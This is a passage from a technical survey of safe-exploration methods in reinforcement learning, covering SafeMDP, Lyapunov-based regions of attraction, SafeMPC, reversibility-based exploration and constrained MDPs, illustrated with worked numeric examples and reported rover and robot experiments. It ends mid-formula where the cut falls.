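The return condition can delay exploration considerably. In an invented example, the threshold is 0, L is 1, and the agent's home has a safety value of 1.5. A one-way step leads from home to P, at a distance of 0.5. The only way back from P runs through Q, which is 1.2 from home. The agent uses β = 2, and its prior and measurement noise both have variance 1, as in the earlier SafeOpt calculation. If its measurements at home average exactly 1.5, it can certify P after 6 measurements but needs 53 to certify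 Q. Until then it has to stay out of P, because it might not be able to leave, whereas SafeOpt would have tested P after 6. If Q were 1.5 or more from home, this agent would never enter P, even if both states were safe.

SafeMDP chooses measurements as SafeOpt does, but it considers only expanders and has to travel to each one along the shortest safe path. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε.

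SafeMDP assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the agent knows in advance where every action leads, so only the safety values are unknown. It also needs a Lipschitz constant, a norm bound and a seed set within which the agent can get from any state to any other. A single state can serve as the seed set if it has an action that leads back to itself. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits only safe states and never gets stuck. After a finite number of measurements, its safe set also contains every state that any method could safely certify from measurements accurate to within ε.

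Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. The result of each move was known in advance (a move north took the rover one metre north), but the heights were not. Safety depended on the direction of travel, so the rover could drive down into a crater and be unable to climb out.

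Over 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked for a way back but not for safety. Every square on its map was reachable from every other, so it drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders and measured the most uncertain safe move stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

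As in the quadrotor tests, the researchers fixed the confidence parameter at 2, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover the whole run. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration on a one-metre grid.

### A region the controller cannot leave

A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many possible states, and its designers rarely know exactly how it will respond. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) starts with an approximate model of the dynamics and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error. It defines safety by a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system reaches its target under a given policy without leaving the set.

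To prove that a set has this property, they use a Lyapunov function. This is a smooth function v of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. Write f(x, u) for the next state after action u in state x, and π for the policy. Suppose that

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state x, other than the target, with v(x) ≤ c. These states form a level set of v, and the condition makes that set a region of attraction. The system can never climb above the level at which it started, much as a ball rolling in a bowl with friction can't rise above its starting height. A check of one step ahead is therefore enough to cover all later steps.

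Since f is partly unknown, the inequality has to hold for every next state within the Gaussian-process bounds. If μ(x, u) is the predicted next state and L_v limits how steeply v can change, the interval for the next value of v is

v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v × β × σ(x, u),

and its upper end must be below v(x). A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and requires an extra margin proportional to the grid spacing.

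A one-dimensional example, again with invented numbers, shows how data enlarge the certified set. Let v(x) = x², and suppose that under the policy the predicted next state is half the current one, with an error of at most 0.1x². In the worst case the next state has size 0.5|x| + 0.1x², which is less than |x| only if |x| is below 5. Ignoring the grid margin, the certified set is every state between −5 and 5. If new data halve the error bound, the set grows to every state between −10 and 10.

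An exploratory action may raise v as long as the worst-case next state stays inside the certified set, because the policy can bring the system back from there. At x = 4 the agent may try an action whose worst outcome is 4.9, although v would rise from 16 to 24. Among the state-action pairs that pass this test, the method chooses the one with the widest interval for the next value of v. It drives the system to that state, tries the action and updates the model. It then looks for the policy and the level c that give the largest certified set, so the set can grow through a better policy as well as a better model. An earlier method, in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), also learned the region through safe experiments, but for a fixed policy.

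The user must supply a Lyapunov function v, Lipschitz constants, a norm bound on the model error and a policy that already stabilises the system in some small region. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set then lies inside the true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of that region. After finitely many measurements, the method also certifies everything it could have certified if it had known the value of v at the next state to within ε throughout the safe set.

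This last guarantee assumes that the agent can reach any state in the certified set to take a measurement there. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that the method therefore needs a simulator that can start from any state, which an agent learning in the real world doesn't have. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit exploration in practice.

The search for the best policy is also intractable, so their practical version improves a neural network by gradient descent. This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. The grid is another obstacle because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and a quadrotor with twelve needs 10²⁴.

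They tested this version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover the pole once it leaned beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy based on it worked only near the upright position. After 50 data points, the new policy had a larger certified region and controlled the pole much better, and the pole never fell during learning. They again set β to 2, so the theorem's joint guarantee did not strictly apply.

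### A plan that always ends somewhere safe

A region of attraction certifies one policy over a whole set of states. It can be easier to certify only the path the system is about to take. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. In model predictive control, a computer plans several actions ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, accepts a plan only if it ends in a known safe region even in the worst case.

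SafeMPC starts from the known present state, uses the Gaussian process to bound the next state, and encloses the possible next states in an ellipsoid. The second action could start from anywhere in that ellipsoid, so the algorithm computes another ellipsoid that contains every possible outcome, and repeats this for each remaining action in the plan. Every ellipsoid has to satisfy the state constraints, and the last has to fit inside the safe region. The planned actions include corrections for deviations from the predicted path, because without them the ellipsoids quickly become too large to be useful.

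After the first action, SafeMPC looks for a new plan, but there may not be one. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an extended version of the work, explains that although the old plan ends with an ellipsoid inside the safe region, there may be no further action that keeps the next ellipsoid inside it. If the search fails, the controller carries out the rest of the old plan and then switches to a backup controller that keeps the system in the safe region.

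The user must therefore provide a safe region, a backup controller that keeps the system inside it, an approximate model, and a norm bound on the model's error. For a self-driving car, the backup controller could simply keep the car near the centre of the lane at low speed. Koller and colleagues concede that a safe region and matching controller are difficult to find for general systems. If the user can provide them, the system satisfies all its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. They don't prove that it will explore everything it safely could, or that its behaviour will become optimal.

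They also tested their algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting with 25 measurements from inside the safe region and with β fixed at 2. They aimed to gather as much information about the model error as possible, using plans of one to five steps. With one-step plans, the pendulum could move only one step outside the safe region, and the algorithm soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was initially so large that exploration slowed.

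An extra step can make a plan impossible. Suppose each step multiplies the existing worst-case error by 1.5 and adds 0.1. After one to five steps, the error is 0.10, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 and 1.32. If the safe region extends 1 unit on either side of the target, the longest plan that can end inside it has four steps. If new data halve the error that each step adds, the five-step error falls to 0.66 and a five-step plan becomes possible. A controller fixed at five steps from the start would have to keep using its backup controller until data from inside the safe region had reduced the error. Koller and colleagues suggest changing the length of the plan during operation.

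An emergency plan can be much shorter than a plan for good performance. A racing driver, for example, has to think further ahead to take a bend quickly than to brake. SafeMPC therefore makes two plans at once that must share at least the first action. In a second experiment, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without being reset, and using two plans gathered more information than using one at every plan length except one step.

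The simpler method of planning for performance alone and then substituting the nearest safe action can fail, as an example in the 2019 paper shows. An agent at position 0 on a number line can move one step left, move one step right or stay. Position −1 is worth 2 but is unsafe, position 1 is worth 1, and all other positions are worth nothing. The planner chooses left, and the nearest safe action is to stay, so the agent remains at 0 forever although it could safely move right. The agent has a perfect model, so this failure is not turn-off, and more data would not help.

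### When actions have random results

The three methods assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. A rover on sand may skid, so a route back that works on the map may fail.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts SafeMDP's conditions to random transitions with known probabilities. The agent may take an action only if, from every state it could land in, it can return to the safe set with probability 1 without leaving the certified states. To find states that allow this, the algorithm checks each candidate for an action that has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the candidates. It removes states that have no such action and repeats the check until nothing changes. With finitely many states, the agent eventually returns, though it may take a long time. Safety still depends on the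 Gaussian-process bounds being correct.

In 80 simulated trials on eight maps, the robot moved in the intended direction 35 per cent of the time and otherwise landed on a neighbouring diagonal. It reached its goal every time without a safety violation. A method that planned as if transitions were deterministic succeeded in 35 per cent of trials and violated the safety limit in the other 65 per cent.

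For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition because tracking the sets takes too much computation. They also assume Gaussian noise, which could move the robot any distance, so no bounded region is certain to contain it. The robot still checks that its likely landing points are safe, but it may get stuck. The table gives results for 425 runs per method, and its last column is calculated from the other two. "Relaxed" means that the algorithm lowered β by 1 per cent whenever it found no target to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45.

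| Method | Reached goal (%) | Violated limit (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores randomness | 41.8 | 49.8 | 8.4 |
| Ignores randomness, relaxed | 48.24 | 51.29 | 0.47 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35 | 6.82 | 22.83 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.47 | 9.88 | 1.65 |

The runs in the last column presumably ended with the robot out of certified options. Relaxing β rescued almost all of these runs but raised the violation rate by about 3 percentage points. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings.

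They also had a simulated robot arm push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them more than 18 degrees. The algorithm treated the unknown effects of contact as random movement. It succeeded in 45 of 55 trials with two violations at one assumed noise level, and in 42 with no violations at a slightly higher level. We can't conclude much about the best setting from such small differences, but both versions did far better than the method that ignored randomness, which succeeded in 20 trials and had 28 violations. A real arm then completed the task in two arrangements of weighted crisp tubes.

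The probabilities of the different outcomes may also be unknown. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, learn them by running each chosen control many times and recording where the system goes. From these runs they estimate the probability that the system is in the safe region and the probability that it ends where someone can reset it. They test a new control only if pessimistic estimates of both are high enough. To begin, they need at least one control known to be safe and to allow a reset. They also need smooth dynamics and norm bounds on both probability functions.

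The resulting guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's. At each moment, the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε, but the probability that it stays there for a whole run can be lower. If ε is 0.1, ten equally likely runs could each leave the safe region for a different tenth of the time. The condition would still hold, even though every run would be unsafe at some point.

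Learning the probabilities also takes a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of tested controls in the theorem, N, grows as 1/η³, where η is the remaining uncertainty. Running each control on the order of N³ times is enough, so the total number of runs grows as 1/η¹², and halving η multiplies it by 4,096. This is an upper bound, and far fewer runs may be enough in practice.

In a two-dimensional simulation with 1,000 iterations, strict limits on the chance of failure kept the method from testing much of the control space. Its mean squared error in predicting safety for randomly chosen controls was 0.70 with a 10 per cent limit and 0.002 with no limit. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that controls close to the limit slow exploration, because the method needs very precise estimates there before it can go further. Exploration may stop there altogether. They prove nothing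 about how much of the control space the method will eventually certify.

### Cheaper estimates

The time it takes to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces Gaussian processes with a local average. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates each state's safety from the measurements within a distance λ. It stores running totals for every state and updates only the nearby ones after a measurement, so an update takes the same time however much data it has collected.

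CoLSafe-MDP keeps SafeMDP's conditions on safety, access and return, and its known, deterministic transitions. It requires a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, but no norm bound. The safety guarantee still holds, and with the same probability the agent eventually follows a nearly optimal policy within the safe states.

But averaging over neighbours blurs the differences between them, so the error bound includes a term L × λ that more data cannot remove. In certifying a new state, this term has the same effect as moving the state λ further away. CoLSafe-MDP can therefore stall at a gap that it could cross with exact knowledge of its certified states.

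The residual error also weakens the guarantee of good performance. In the experiments, L was 0.08, λ was 1, and each reward counted 1 per cent less for every step of delay. With these values in the theorem's formula, the policy could fall short of the best safe one by more than 16 units of total reward, out of a possible 100 if no single reward exceeds 1.

On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, exploration with CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds and had no safety violations. SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP against 674 for SNO-MDP, but 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. SNO-MDP was also set to stop expanding once its best policy led back into the certified area, so its smaller set was partly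 intended. The speed gain is clearer, although the researchers acknowledge that their algorithm needs more measurements.

### Learned models and ActSafe

None of these methods can handle a robot that acts on camera images, because a grid over all possible images or a list of certified states would be far too large. ActSafe instead certifies whole policies. It assumes that the dynamics are unknown and noisy but that the cost of each state and action is known. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most d. This is a looser standard than SafeMDP's, because the cost of a single episode can exceed d.

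ActSafe starts with at least one safe policy, which could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It computes the highest expected cost of this policy under any model consistent with the data. If that cost is far enough below d, ActSafe also certifies policies that behave similarly. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs the certified policy that could lead through the most uncertain parts of the model. It then looks for the certified policy with the highest reward.

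As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe runs only safe policies and finds a nearly optimal one after finitely many episodes. The proof requires Lipschitz constants, Gaussian noise of known size and a norm bound on the dynamics. It covers Gaussian processes and can be extended to other models with valid confidence bounds.

Their formula requires two policies to be very similar. For example, in an episode of 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for both costs and dynamics, a certified policy that is 5 units below the limit can be used to certify another only if the two policies' actions differ by no more than about 0.00005 on average. The formula is this strict because a small difference in action can change every later state, and it allows for the worst of these changes at each step.

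The practical version of ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with a deep neural network and can learn from images. It builds on Dreamer, which learns a compressed model of its environment and uses it for planning. On standard simulated benchmarks, this version had significantly fewer constraint violations than competing methods, but there is no proof that its uncertainty estimates are valid, so safety during learning is not guaranteed.

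## Exploring only where a way back exists

SafeMDP enters a state only if a certified path leads back from it, but it also limits how dangerous each state may be. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had earlier proposed defining safety solely as the ability to return. They had in mind how people learn to control things that can break. A novice lifts a model helicopter slightly off the ground, lands it, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. A skier avoids a slope into a valley with no lift.

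Most exploration algorithms just add a bonus for uncertain options, without checking that the agent can get back. The proofs that this leads to good behaviour assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent can then try everything, because it can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical machines violate this assumption, since they would break long before the agent had explored much.

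### Safety as the chance of getting home

In their setting, the agent has a home state and a belief about how its environment works. It follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random moment, perhaps because the helicopter is low on fuel. It then switches to a return policy, which brings it back to its home state. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

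P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

This probability averages over the agent's belief, the random results of its actions and the time of the recall. Here δ is the success rate the user demands, whereas for SafeOpt and SafeMDP it was the failure rate the user would accept. The agent must choose in advance one return policy to use in all the environments it considers possible.

For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel gave the recall the same probability r at every step. They set r to 0.01 in small grid worlds and 0.001 in a simulation of Mars, so the recall comes after an average of roughly 100 and 1,000 steps, respectively.

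Averaging over the recall time has the odd consequence that a plan can count as safe even if it ends with a jump into a pit. If r is 0.01, a plan to explore harmlessly for 229 steps and jump at the 230th is 0.9-safe, because the recall has a 90 per cent chance of coming before the jump. In practice the agent replans after every step, and no new plan can include a jump that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps, so the agent never jumps.

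### Simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that look simpler. The versions here are simplified further.

A list of safe states and actions isn't enough if actions have random results. Suppose an action drops the agent into a pit 10 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. After taking this action twice, the agent can still get home with probability 0.81. After three times, the probability is 0.73, and an agent that keeps taking the action will eventually fall in. If δ, the required probability of return, is 0.8, the action is acceptable twice but not three times, so it can't be listed as either safe or unsafe. Safety therefore has to be a property of policies. SafeMDP can use a list because its transitions are deterministic, and Safe Stochastic Explorer can because it requires the agent to be able to return with probability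 1.

The definition requires a single return policy for the whole belief because the agent may not know the way home even if every possible environment contains one. Suppose a one-way step leads from home to B, where the path forks. One branch leads home and the other into a trap, and the agent thinks either branch is equally likely to be the way home. At B it has to guess, so its chance of getting home is only 0.5, even though a way home exists in both cases.

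The last alternative is to compute the chance of return in the average model, which gives every transition its mean probability under the belief. Suppose a gate on the way home is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked. In the average model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. Its real chance of getting through is 50 per cent, no matter how often it pushes.

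### Why nobody computes it exactly

Even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a problem of finding a way home. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "X or Y or not Z", is satisfied.

In the translation, each clause becomes a group of three states, one for each of its terms. To get home, the agent has to pass through one state in every group, and it can leave a state only if that state's term is true. The agent's belief gives every assignment of truth values the same probability. A return policy therefore picks one term from each clause, and it works only in environments where all those terms are true. Such an environment exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With δ set close enough to zero,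 an algorithm that could determine whether a safe policy exists would also solve the puzzle.

### The average model with a penalty

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check. They use the average model again but subtract a penalty for the uncertainty it leaves out.

Let P be the probability that a certain action leads to a certain next state, and let p be its mean under the belief. Let V be the probability of getting home from that next state. The agent is uncertain about both P and V, and

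E[P × V] = p × E[V] + E[(P − p) × V].

The average model leaves out the last term, the covariance between P and V. At the gate, for instance, the agent is most likely to stay outside in the environments where it can't get home from there.

V is hard to compute, but it is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. The last term would be lowest if V were 1 whenever P is below its mean and 0 whenever P is above it. It therefore can't be lower than E[min(0, P − p)]. Adding up this quantity over all possible next states gives

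penalty = Σ E[min(0, P − p)],

which is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative if it doesn't. The chance of getting home in the average model, plus the expected penalties along the way, is never higher than the actual chance under the belief.

The theorem in the conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper has a maximum instead of a minimum, which would turn the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. The theorem in the full version and the algorithm in both versions have the minimum.

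One of their grid worlds shows how much safety the bound gives away. The agent could move east, but its way back would involve a step that is possible with probability 0.8. This step either always works or never does, and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. If the step never works, the chance of success is 0.8 below its mean. If it always works, the chance of staying put is 0.2 below its mean. The penalty is therefore

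0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.32.

Write v for the resulting bound on the chance of getting home. In the average model, a failed attempt means paying the penalty and trying again, so

v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the bound doubles the risk of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two, and their agent moves east only if δ is at most 0.6. Without the penalty, the equation would give v = 1, which repeats the mistake about the gate. Half the penalty would give exactly 0.8.

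The overestimate grows with the length of the route. If the route home has n such steps and each works independently with probability q, the same calculation gives v = 1 − 2n(1 − q). With 25 steps and q = 0.98, the bound is 0, although the agent would get home about 60 per cent of the time.

### Planning the return before the outing

With the bound in place, the algorithm can solve two ordinary planning problems in sequence. In the first, the agent acts in the average model, where it receives a reward of 1 for reaching home and incurs the penalty at every step on the way. The solution gives the best return policy and, for each state s, a lower bound v(s) on the chance of getting home from s.

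The algorithm then looks for the exploration policy with the highest expected reward, including the exploration bonus, that satisfies

E[Σ (r × v(s) + (1 − r) × penalty)] ≥ δ.

The sum runs over the steps up to the recall. Its first part is the chance that the recall comes in state s and the agent gets home from there, and its second part accounts for uncertainty about where the outward journey leads. The problem is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Linear programming can solve it efficiently.

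The solution usually chooses between some actions at random, and in the experiments this sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take the safest of the proposed actions. The agent observes the result, updates its belief and solves both problems again. It stops when no exploration bonuses are left.

### Out of the crater

In the grid-world experiments, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An ordinary explorer soon dropped into a hole it couldn't climb out of. The safe explorer uncovered the whole map. On another map, it avoided a descent at first, then made it after seeing a route back up.

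The larger experiment simulated a rover on real Martian terrain, 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre, for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5. It started with a rough height map from satellite images and could measure heights remotely, though the measurements became less accurate with distance. The rover needed these remote measurements because it had to learn about a slope before driving down it.

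Moldovan and Abbeel measured success by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell, calculated as the entropy of the height map.

| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible, presumably because the model gives every height a Gaussian distribution and so no slope is certain to be passable.

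The rover learned least without a safety constraint because it soon got stuck in a crater, where there was little left to measure. Even the strictest workable constraint more than doubled what it learned. The constraint ruled out some informative moves but kept the rover mobile for the rest of the run. Safe exploration also uncovered a larger share of randomly generated grid worlds.

The penalty kept the rover from getting trapped, since a constraint on the average model alone did as badly as no constraint, even at δ = 0.98. In that model, a rover that keeps trying a slope with a small chance of being passable will eventually get through, so almost every crater appears to have an exit.

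The agent learned nearly five times as much under the loosest constraint as under the strictest. More caution helped up to a point and then reduced learning, but Moldovan and Abbeel give only one figure for each level of caution, so luck may explain part of the difference.

### Limits of the guarantee

There may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. An agent that can wait safely at home can always satisfy it by waiting, but a helicopter in mid-air might be unable to. The factor of two makes the algorithm reject some policies that are safe enough, so it is more likely to find none. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel have the agent stop exploring in such cases and maximise safety instead.

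The workshop paper also describes a closer approximation, which repeatedly corrects the average model for the current policy and finds a new policy. This method can oscillate forever between policies that may be arbitrarily bad. Limiting the change in each round prevents the oscillation, but the method may then settle on a policy that is only locally optimal.

For the version with the penalty, they prove safety but not that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely could. Four years later, Turchetta and colleagues described SafeMDP's proof of full exploration as the first for a Markov decision process with a safety constraint. They also criticised the earlier method for solving a large linear program at every step. At 5.86 seconds each, 15,000 steps take about a day of computing. That delay per step might be fine for a rover that takes about a quarter of an hour to cross one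 20-metre square, but not for a helicopter.

Risk can also accumulate, because after each step the algorithm treats the agent's present state as its new home and can accept the same risk again. If δ is 0.98 and every move actually has a 2 per cent chance of being irreversible, the agent is more likely than not to be stuck after 35 moves. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn more generally that if a guarantee covers each step separately, an agent that runs for long enough will eventually do something dangerous.

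An agent can also cause harm and still be able to return. For example, a car that hits a pedestrian can usually still drive home. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows further constraints, such as a deadline for the return or a limit on the chance of leaving a predefined safe set, but the user has to know which ones to add.

### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

The Martian rover had no prior knowledge of the terrain heights, but it had an exact rule for which slopes it could climb. Roderick and colleagues note that Moldovan and Abbeel's method always needs such a rule to determine the result of an action once the agent has observed the relevant terrain features. Later methods let the agent learn such rules from experience.

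Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose that the agent once took action a' in state s' and landed in s''. If it now takes action a in state s, it must land within

L_s × d(s, s') + L_a × d(a, a')

of s'', where d is a distance and L_s and L_a are Lipschitz constants. Every past transition gives such a circle, and the true result must lie in all of them. The agent takes an action only if the entire overlap lies in its safe set, from which it knows how to get back to the states it started with. There is no probability in this guarantee, so if the environment is deterministic and the constants are large enough, the agent never gets stuck.

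One experiment compared several rules for choosing the next action on a simulated robot that makes short jumps on ever steeper ground. The robot could in principle have explored 6.6 units in each direction. One rule always chose the action with the largest expected growth of the safe set. It pushed the boundary to 6.2 on one side and only 1.7 on the other, and the robot stayed near the farther edge from the 220th action to the 2,000th. Every action there had a slightly uncertain result, so the expected growth nearby stayed high enough that the rule never sent the robot to the other side. The choice of measurements caused this stall, because the robot could have expanded its safe set by going elsewhere. A rule that chose actions by how much they reduced uncertainty about all transitions did better, although no rule reached the full safe region within 600 actions.

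Both test environments were one-dimensional. The boundary that the agent has to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also can't handle random results.

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm by Roderick and colleagues, allows actions to have random results with unknown probabilities. The agent knows in advance which situations are analogous and how much their transition probabilities can differ, so it can learn about a dangerous situation by experimenting in a similar safe one. The paper gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground.

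ASE also requires a known minimum probability τ for any possible result of an action. The agent can then rule out a result that has not appeared after enough attempts. If τ is 0.1, for example, a possible result has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing to appear in 44 attempts. Without such a minimum, no finite number of attempts could show that a fall is impossible.

The agent first makes an optimistic plan, which would earn the most reward if every uncertainty turned out in its favour. It follows this plan only if it can certify as safe every state and action the plan might involve. Otherwise, it explores analogous states and actions that could help it certify the rest, and ignores parts of the environment that the plan doesn't need. After any new action, the agent must be able to return to the initial safe set with probability 1 without taking a dangerous action.

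With a probability that the user chooses, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also acts nearly optimally at all but a limited number of steps. The second guarantee assumes that the agent can always find a close enough analogy for every step of a return path. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the agent might become unable to expand its safe set and remain suboptimal forever.

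In two small simulated environments, ASE reached no unsafe states, while three standard methods without safety checks reached between 83 and 5,016 on average. ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than safe versions of the standard methods, which explored in every direction.

### Learning to reset

For a robot with many joints, nobody can list the states or write down a useful set of analogies. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the agent learn its return policy by trial and error along with its task. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to restore the initial state. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to restore that state, which the paper calls a hard reset.

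The reset policy can also block actions. While it learns, it estimates how well it could recover from each action in each state. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold, the agent cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the forward policy can go further.

On a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a puck, the method matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many hard resets. On a task in which a simulated runner could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a substantially higher reward, partly because the agent spent less time lying at the bottom. Having a way back helped even in a task with no irreversible states, catching a ball in a cup, because an agent that never reset kept the ball in the cup once it had caught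 it and got no further practice.

Since the estimates may be wrong, the agent uses several, each from a separately trained network. A pessimistic rule cancels an action if any estimate is below the threshold, and an optimistic rule does so only if all of them are. In a small grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. When the threshold was high, the pessimistic agent failed to solve the task, as did an agent that used the average estimate. This makes sense, because an agent that cancels an action gets no evidence that the reset policy could have recovered from it. But in the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the estimates may generalise better there, so the agent can learn about an action from similar ones.

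None of this protects the agent at the start, because it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. The method therefore suits tasks where someone can undo a failure, such as by picking a puck up off the floor. It doesn't suit flying a helicopter, where a crash may be irreversible.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) accept that the agent will sometimes get stuck, and they try to reduce its supervisor's work. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states. It assigns these states a lower value than all others and asks for help when the agent seems to be in one.

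The classifier needs examples labelled by a person. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so the supervisor only has to find the moment when the agent got stuck. The supervisor labels the state in the middle of the run, then the one in the middle of whichever half contains that moment, and so on, which takes about 14 labels for a run of 16,000 steps. On simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

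Xie and colleagues also prove a loose bound on how much errors in the classifier can reduce the total reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count 1 per cent less for each step of delay, so that the total can't exceed 100. If the classifier's estimates are off by at most 0.01, the bound allows a loss of over 200. The errors would have to be about twenty times smaller to guarantee a loss of no more than around 10.

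### Estimating what can be undone

An agent can also estimate reversibility without a supervisor or a reset policy. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes learning a function h from recorded behaviour. The change in h between two states indicates how much easier it is to go one way than the other, and averages zero if both directions are equally easy. The estimate depends on the policy that produced the data, which may be random. A random policy will hardly ever reassemble a dismantled engine, but a mechanic can, so relying on this estimate may rule out actions that a skilled agent could undo.

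*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback that undoes bad moves. In two small benchmark environments, this reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99 per cent compared with a standard learning method, and increased total reward by 55 to 66 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the rollback. The part of the reversibility estimate that judges whether one state normally comes before another did harm without rollback. The study leaves real-world equivalents of rollback, for instance in robotics, to future work. If an agent can always undo its last move, its environment is ergodic by construction, so these results may not carry over to machines that can break.

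## Keeping expected harm within a budget

The constrained MDP, which Moldovan and Abbeel use to limit the risk of getting stuck, can limit other kinds of harm too. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where the user chooses the budget d. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

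A safe set rules out anything that might cross a limit even once. This is reasonable for crashes, but many harms are better measured as a rate or an average. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of the average power that a wireless transmitter radiates and how often a self-driving car brakes or accelerates. A single press of the brake is not a failure, and a budget lets the agent accept some harm where it brings the most reward or information.

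Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of harm, but then someone has to guess how large the penalty should be. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a circle wider than its permitted area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of harm, the robot did a massive amount of harm, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

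### Planning with visit frequencies

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can find the best policy by linear programming. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), first published in 1999. The method searches over visit frequencies instead of policies. Let q(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. For episodes of fixed length, with the time step included in the state, the program is

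maximise Σ q(s, a) × r(s, a)

subject to Σ q(s, a) × c(s, a) ≤ d,

and, for every state s' before the end of the episode,

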